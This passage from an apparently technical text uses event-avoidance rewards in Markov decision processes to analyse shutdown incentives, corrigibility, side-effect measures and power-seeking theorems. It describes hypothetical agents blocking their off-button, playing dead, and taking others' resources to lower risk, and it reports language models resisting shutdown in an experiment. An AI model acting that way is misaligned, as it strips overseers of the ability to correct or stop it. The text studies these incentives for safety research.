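Checking a given policy is hard for the same reason as finding one. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) prove in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* that a program cannot certify from samples that a fixed policy is certain to reach a target, such as a robot's home, because the only transition that leads to the target may be too rare to show up in the samples. Certifying that a policy avoids a bad event is harder in one respect, because no number of observations can rule out a rare route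 to the event, whereas a single observation can prove that a rare route to a target exists.

A known lower bound makes certification possible here too, but the required accuracy grows exponentially with the distance to the target. If the target is up to five steps away and every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.1, the guarantee holds only if the program learns the transition probabilities with a total error below about $3 \times 10^{-8}$. Much less accuracy may be enough in practice. Akshay and colleagues computed certificates for seven processes and then slightly changed the transition probabilities. All seven remained valid, including three for which the theory gave no guarantee.

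No lower bound is needed when there is a deadline. Suppose the machine with two switches has to last only 1,000 steps. If 300,000 trials of one switch pass without a breakdown, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that its risk per step is at most 0.00001. Holding that switch for 1,000 steps then breaks the machine with probability at most 0.01, however small the true $p$ is.

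## Avoidance goals in theories of intelligent agents

Theorists of intelligent agents ask how any agent with a given goal would treat its options, its resources and the people who can switch it off, whereas engineers look for a policy for a particular robot and event. The identity $V^{*}(s) = -p_{\min}(s)$ gives exact answers to the theorists' questions when the agent's only goal is to avoid an event.

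### The worth of options and resources

Suppose such an agent gains new options, for instance an extra action in some state, while its old actions keep their effects. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies it had before and $\Pi'$ the larger set it has now. Each old policy is still in $\Pi'$ and causes the event with the same probability as before, so

$$\inf_{\pi \in \Pi'} \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}_{s}(T < \infty) \;\le\; \inf_{\pi \in \Pi} \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}_{s}(T < \infty),$$

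and the optimal value cannot fall. The option of waiting safely in the yard raised the value of the junction from −0.0784 to −0.04. A third route with a risk of 0.20 would leave it at −0.0784, because the robot would never take that route. The condition about the old actions matters. If the owner sees the robot with a new tool and locks the gate to the detour, the tool can lower the robot's value.

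Free information cannot make an agent worse off either, as Tarsney (2025) explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. An agent that learns something before it acts can still ignore it, so the information adds policies and removes none. Suppose crossing the road breaks the robot with probability 0.02 in light traffic and 0.18 in heavy traffic, and the two are equally likely. If the robot cannot see the traffic, crossing has the usual risk of 0.10, so it takes the detour, which has a risk of 0.0784. If it can see the traffic, it crosses when traffic is light and takes the detour when traffic is heavy, which lowers its risk by 0.0292, to (0.02 + 0.0784)/2 = 0.0492.

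To find the worth of a resource, add the amount $k$ of it to the state. Raising the amount from $k$ to $k'$ changes the optimal value by

$$V^{*}(s,k') - V^{*}(s,k) = p_{\min}(s,k) - p_{\min}(s,k'),$$

which is exactly the drop in the minimum event probability. A bumper that halves the risk of the drive from the yard, to 0.02, lowers the risk of the detour to 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.02 = 0.0592. The bumper is worth 0.0192 at the junction, 0.02 in the yard and nothing at home. Bright paint that lowers the risk of crossing from 0.10 to 0.05 is worth 0.0284 at the junction. The bumper and the paint together are worth no more than the paint alone, because a painted robot crosses the road and never uses the bumper.

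Consequences that the reward leaves out don't affect the agent's choices. If the robot in the yard could lower the risk of the drive from 0.040 to 0.039 by spending all its owner's savings or knocking down a neighbour's house, it would do so. The only limit is the risk of a breakdown while getting the improvement. If that risk is $x$, the robot goes ahead when $x + (1-x) \times 0.039 < 0.040$, which means when $x$ is below about 0.00104.

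How much such an agent would acquire depends on how low the risk can go. In a yard where waiting is safe, the minimum probability is 0, so additional resources have no value. If every policy leaves a risk of at least 0.0001 at every step, every policy has the value −1, and resources are again worthless unless the designer adds a discount or a deadline. Resources stay valuable indefinitely when each one lowers the remaining risk but none removes it, as with the guard who chose a higher level of precaution every night.

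### Shutdown as the event

*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) models shutdown as a set of states that an agent cannot leave. If a designer marks these states as bad, an agent that maximizes the event reward makes its own shutdown as unlikely as possible. Suppose someone may press the agent's off-button. The probability of shutdown is 0.30 if the agent leaves the button alone, 0.10 if it blocks the button, and 0.90 if it tries to press the button itself. The agent blocks the button, and its value is −0.10.

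A designer can create this incentive by accident. If the bad event is "the parcel has not arrived by midnight", shutting down the courier robot before it delivers the parcel makes the event certain. The robot then has a reason to block its shutdown button, even though the reward function has no term for shutdown.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, describes an agent with the opposite incentive. In the summary by Gunter and colleagues, the agent knows its environment and receives only negative rewards while it runs and a reward of 0 after shutdown. Its best policy is to shut down immediately if possible, which makes it fairly safe but useless. Because the agent receives rewards before shutdown, its value is not minus the probability of shutdown, and the result only resembles the identity.

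A designer who combines the two kinds of reward has to check which incentive is stronger. Suppose an agent receives $-r$ for each step it runs and −1 once on shutdown, with a discount factor $\gamma$. Running forever has the value $-r/(1-\gamma)$, and switching off at once has the value $-r - \gamma$, so switching off is better when $r > 1 - \gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty of more than 0.01 per step makes the agent seek shutdown instead of avoiding it.

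Stuart Armstrong's method of utility indifference, from 2010, aims to give the agent no reason to change the probability of shutdown in either direction. Suppose the agent expects a reward of $v$ if it keeps running and $w$ if it shuts down. The designer adds a compensation of $v - w$ on shutdown. If shutdown has probability $q$, the agent's expected reward is

$$(1-q)\,v + q\,(w + v - w) = v,$$

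whatever $q$ is.

| Reward | Value if shutdown has probability $q$ | Best $q$ for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| −1 on shutdown, 0 otherwise | $-q$ | As low as possible |
| Total of $-L$ for running on, 0 on shutdown | $-(1-q)L$ | As high as possible |
| $v$ for running on, with compensation on shutdown | $v$ | Any |

An indifferent agent can still change the probability as a side effect. If the quickest way to finish its task involves cutting the wire to the off-button, the agent has no reason to avoid doing so. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adds that indifference does not make an agent honest or ensure that any agents it builds will also be indifferent.

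A related method trains agents to be neutral about how long they run. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who score an agent's neutrality by

$$-\sum_{l} \Pr(L = l)\, \log_2 \Pr(L = l),$$

where $L$ is the length of the run. The score is highest when all possible lengths are equally likely. In simple grid games, their agents learned to be almost perfectly neutral while collecting nearly as many coins as possible for each length. Thorstad objects that neutrality sacrifices the benefits of running longer. In one game, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary learner presses the button to collect more coins, but a neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the longer run offers. The neutral agent also differs from an indifferent one, because its score gives it a reason to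 move the probability of an early end towards 1/2.

A designer might instead penalise disobedience by marking as bad any state in which the agent is still running ten steps after someone pressed the button. If the agent can always stop in time, obeying has value 0. But if stopping fails 1 per cent of the time, the bad event has probability 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.003 when the agent leaves the button alone and 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001 when it blocks the button, so the agent blocks it. To prevent this, the designer has to count blocking the button as part of the bad event.

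States that merely resemble shutdown cause a further problem. Gunter and colleagues consider a process in which every nearly optimal policy shuts down within $N$ steps on average. They prove that in a sufficiently similar process, policies close enough to optimal shut down within $N+1$ steps on average, unless they "play dead" by going to a state that closely resembles shutdown but that the agent can leave. A policy that plays dead may never shut down, however small the difference between the two processes. The paper also bounds how quickly the probability of never shutting down can rise as the process changes, for agents with a fixed policy, such as language models.

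### Side effects and intentions

Some measures of an agent's behaviour combine the largest and smallest probabilities of events, and a program can compute these probabilities as optimal values. One of them, relative reachability, comes from the 2018 paper on side effects that related discounted values to event probabilities. Let $p_{\max}(s,z)$ be the largest probability with which any policy can reach state $z$ from state $s$. Without a discount, the penalty for being in state $s$ is

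$$\frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{z \in S} \max\bigl\{\,p_{\max}(b,z) - p_{\max}(s,z),\; 0\,\bigr\},$$

where $b$ is a baseline state, for example the state in which the process would be if the agent had done nothing. Each $p_{\max}$ is the optimal value under a reward of +1 for reaching $z$, so the measure uses the identity once for every state.

Suppose the baseline is the junction. From there, the robot can reach the junction with probability 1, the yard with 0.96, home with 0.9216 and "broken" with 0.10. From home it can reach only home. The penalty for being at home is therefore (1 + 0.96 + 0 + 0.10)/4 = 0.515, compared with 0.72 for being broken. The sum includes 0.10 because a robot at home can no longer break, and the measure counts losing access to "broken" the same way as losing access to any other state.

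Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed in 2020, generalises this idea. It penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a range of auxiliary goals. If one of these goals is to avoid an event, the penalty for that goal is the absolute change in the event's minimum probability. Fitting the bumper at the junction would then incur a penalty of 0.0192, which equals the bumper's value to an agent that avoids breaking. Relative reachability would not penalise this gain in control, because it counts only losses. When the auxiliary goals are not about events, attainable utility preservation still compares optimal values, but those values are not probabilities.

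Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, uses extreme event probabilities to judge whether an agent behaves as if it intended an event. Let $p_{\max}(s)$ be the largest probability of the event under any policy, and let $r$ be its probability under the agent's policy $\pi$. The agency $\sigma$ and the intention quotient $\rho$ are

$$\sigma(s) = p_{\max}(s) - p_{\min}(s), \qquad \rho_{\pi}(s) = \frac{r - p_{\min}(s)}{p_{\max}(s) - p_{\min}(s)}.$$

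A quotient of 1 means the agent makes the event as likely as it can, and 0 means as unlikely as it can. Agency measures how much the agent's choices matter, and so how much evidence they provide. At the junction, crossing has a quotient of 1 and the detour a quotient of 0, but the agency is only 0.0216. Both measures use the identity for individual policies, by which $r$, $p_{\min}$ and $p_{\max}$ are the negatives of the values of the agent's policy, the best policy and the worst policy, respectively, under the event reward.

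Cano Córdoba proves that asking whether the agent intends to avoid the event gives the same information. The agent's policy avoids the event with probability $1-r$. The largest probability of avoiding it is $1-p_{\min}$ and the smallest is $1-p_{\max}$, so their difference is again $\sigma$. The quotient for avoidance is

$$\frac{(1-r) - (1-p_{\max})}{p_{\max} - p_{\min}} = \frac{p_{\max} - r}{p_{\max} - p_{\min}} = 1 - \rho_{\pi}.$$

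Both numbers depend on which policies are compared. If the robot could also stay at the junction, $p_{\min}$ would fall to 0 and the detour's quotient would rise from 0 to 0.0784/0.10 = 0.784, although the robot behaves as before. The definitions therefore allow the analyst to exclude unreasonable policies.

In a simulated accident, a car hits a pedestrian on a wet road where a parked truck blocks the view. Cano Córdoba excluded policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. In the moments before the collision, the quotient averaged 0.73, weighted by agency, but the average agency was only 0.18, below the 0.5 required for a verdict. The program therefore added variations of the scene, such as a less slippery road or no truck. Over 21 scenes, the quotient was 0.84 and the agency reached 0.50, enough for a verdict of intention.

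The verdict was correct, since Cano Córdoba had programmed the car to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. A cautious driver had a quotient of 0.14. A reckless driver that ignored pedestrians had 0.53, and the method gave no verdict on it even after 100 scenes. The experiment used three hand-made drivers and did not compare the verdicts with human judgements. The method also cannot distinguish intention from a systematic fault, so a car that misreads speed limits of 30 as 80 would appear to speed on purpose.

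### One reward or five

AI researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it and shut it down. Nayebi uses five conditions, adapted from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. Under these conditions, the agent shuts down when asked, does not stop people from pressing the shutdown button, has no incentive to press it itself, builds only agents that also accept shutdown, and otherwise pursues its task.

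Nayebi argues that no single reward can meet all five conditions in every environment with these three features. The first is an action "off" that leads to a reward of 0 forever. An agent that expects a positive total from continuing does not choose it. The second is an action "rewire" that replaces all later rewards with a constant $\bar{r}$, which is more than twice the largest ordinary reward. The agent chooses "rewire" whenever it can, because a total of $\bar{r}/(1-\gamma)$ exceeds anything it could earn otherwise. The third is that some catastrophic states carry positive rewards. If a large enough reward lies behind a catastrophic state, the best policy goes through that state.

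The theorem does not cover the event reward, which gives a catastrophe −1 instead of a positive number. An agent with the event reward has no reason to refuse "off", since continuing is never worth more than 0, and no reward can tempt it through a catastrophe. But it still isn't corrigible. Whenever continuing carries any risk, it switches itself off, which violates the condition about pressing its own button. It also chooses "rewire", because any positive constant is better than a reward that is never above 0. (The argument about "rewire" assumes that the agent counts the rewards it will receive after the change. An agent that judged the future by its present reward function would have no such incentive.)

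As an alternative, Nayebi adds up five terms with weights $\alpha_1 > \alpha_2 > \dots > \alpha_5$, so that a more important term always outweighs the less important ones:

| Term | What it rewards | Use of event probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching off | Expected value is $1 - 2\Pr(\text{does not wait})$ |
| 2 | Leaving access to the off-switch unchanged | Minus the change in the probability that the switch works |
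| 3 | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | Expected value is $1 - 2\Pr(\text{any lie})$ |
| 4 | Small changes to auxiliary goals | Only if the goals concern events |
| 5 | The task, with values between $-B$ and $B$ | None in general |

Terms 1 and 3 use the identity, apart from the scale, because maximising either one minimises the probability of an event in that round. Term 2 resembles the identity but does not use it, because it penalises any change in a probability, including an increase in the chance that the switch works.

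With $B = 1$, the weights 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy the conditions in the single-round theorem if any change to the auxiliary goals is penalized by at least 0.5. Waiting then scores at least 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2, while acting without approval scores at most −10 + 6 + 1 = −3, so the agent always waits. The weighted sum still assigns a single number to each history, so its important difference from the rewards in the impossibility theorem is the behaviour it rewards rather than the number of parts it has.

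The guarantee weakens over several rounds, because an action also affects later rewards. The proof requires the gain from correcting a violation to exceed the greatest possible effect on later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that effect could be 99 times as large as the largest possible gain. Nayebi acknowledges that raising the weights isn't enough for discount factors of 1/2 or more, and suggests limiting the size of the rewards.

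Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility with positive probability. The proof uses an agent that misbehaves only if some other program eventually halts, which no general method can predict. This obstacle arises because the theorem allows arbitrary programs. For a finite process with known transitions and a fixed policy with finite memory, a graph search can determine whether a violation has positive probability.

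### Do most goals favour avoiding shutdown?

An agent with a reward of −1 for shutdown avoids shutdown because avoiding it is part of its goal. Some AI researchers claim much more broadly that agents with almost any goal will avoid shutdown and seek power, because both help them achieve that goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) express this claim mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

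Suppose an agent maximizes its average reward per step and can either shut down or stay forever in room A or room B. There are six ways to assign the rewards 3, 1 and 0 to these three states. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other four. Turner and colleagues prove a general version that covers all the ways of reassigning any reward function's rewards to different states. As long as the agent can also stay forever in at least one other state, the assignments that make it best to end in shutdown never outnumber those that make it best to end somewhere else.

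They also define the power that a state gives an agent as an average over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\bigl[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma) - R(s)\bigr].$$

If the reward of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3. If $\mathcal{D}$ contains only the event reward, power outside the bad states is a multiple of the discounted value, so it ranks states by how well the agent can avoid the event. The theorems count goals, so in general they only resemble the identity, which describes one goal exactly.

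Turner and colleagues note that their results cover only optimal policies in finite processes. The counting argument also gives every reassignment of the rewards equal weight, although designers try to choose good rewards.

Tarsney defends part of the claim in a more general setting, where an agent chooses between situations that each offer a set of lotteries over final outcomes. The agent's utilities are random, and no outcome is more likely than another to have a high utility. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. The proof begins with the same argument as for an avoiding agent, that additional options cannot lower the best expected utility.

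But Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can predict the more likely choice between every pair of situations. Suppose there are four outcomes. In the first situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that wants to avoid a single outcome prefers the first situation, where it can lower that outcome's probability to 0 instead of 1/6. An agent that wants a single outcome prefers the second, where it can raise that outcome's probability to 1/2 instead of 1/3. An agent with an avoidance goal therefore seeks a particular kind of power, the ability to rule outcomes out.

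Tarsney concludes that the argument is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome. An agent with the event reward may need much less power, because a single risk-free option gives it the highest possible value.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the step from such theorems to the claim that AI agents will seize power from humanity. One objection is that avoiding shutdown is a much weaker aim than taking control of the world. People find money useful, but most would not rob a bank for it, because they also care about other things. This objection has less force against an agent whose only reward is the event reward, because it has no other goals to restrain it. That agent would still seek control over people only if doing so lowered the total probability of the event, including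 the risk from the attempt itself.

Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there and staying, so designers could avoid the danger by offering agents a Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead treat all of Dreamland as another form of shutdown, counting states does not predict what it will do. This dilemma does not arise for the identity, because the size of Dreamland makes no difference to an agent with the event reward. All that matters about Dreamland's states is whether they are marked as bad.

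The most basic objection is that reassigning rewards shows little about which goals an agent is likely to have. If someone values helping an old lady at 1 and robbing her at −100, upbringing and experience made the opposite values unlikely, and Thorstad argues that training can do the same for an AI agent. The identity cannot settle whether training would produce an avoidance goal either, because it only describes what an agent with such a goal would do.

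In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad makes a similar objection to a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training, however the function treats unfamiliar states. Most of these functions favour avoiding shutdown in some new situations. Thorstad replies that trained agents apply what they have learned to new cases. For example, an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one.

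Thorstad also reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. With instructions to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3, 0 for GPT-5 and 72 for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, or why the shutdown was necessary. Like the courier robot, the models had a task that shutdown would interrupt, so their resistance does not show that they valued survival for its own sake.

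Elliott Thornley's 2024 theorem concerns agents that can influence their own off-button. Under six assumptions, such an agent will block the button if it prefers what it expects from staying on to what it expects from being off. Thorstad replies that people are more likely to request a shutdown when something is about to go wrong, so the request is evidence that can change what the agent expects from staying on.

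Whether this reply works for an avoiding agent depends on the event. Suppose the event is an accident, which happens with probability 0.01 if a machine keeps running and 0.02 if it stops abruptly. Without a request, the machine keeps running. Suppose its operators ask it to stop in 90 per cent of the cases where running on would cause an accident and in 5 per cent of the others. After a request, the probability of an accident from running on is

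$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.90}{0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.15,$$

so the machine stops. If the event were its own shutdown, the same request would only give it more reason to block the button.
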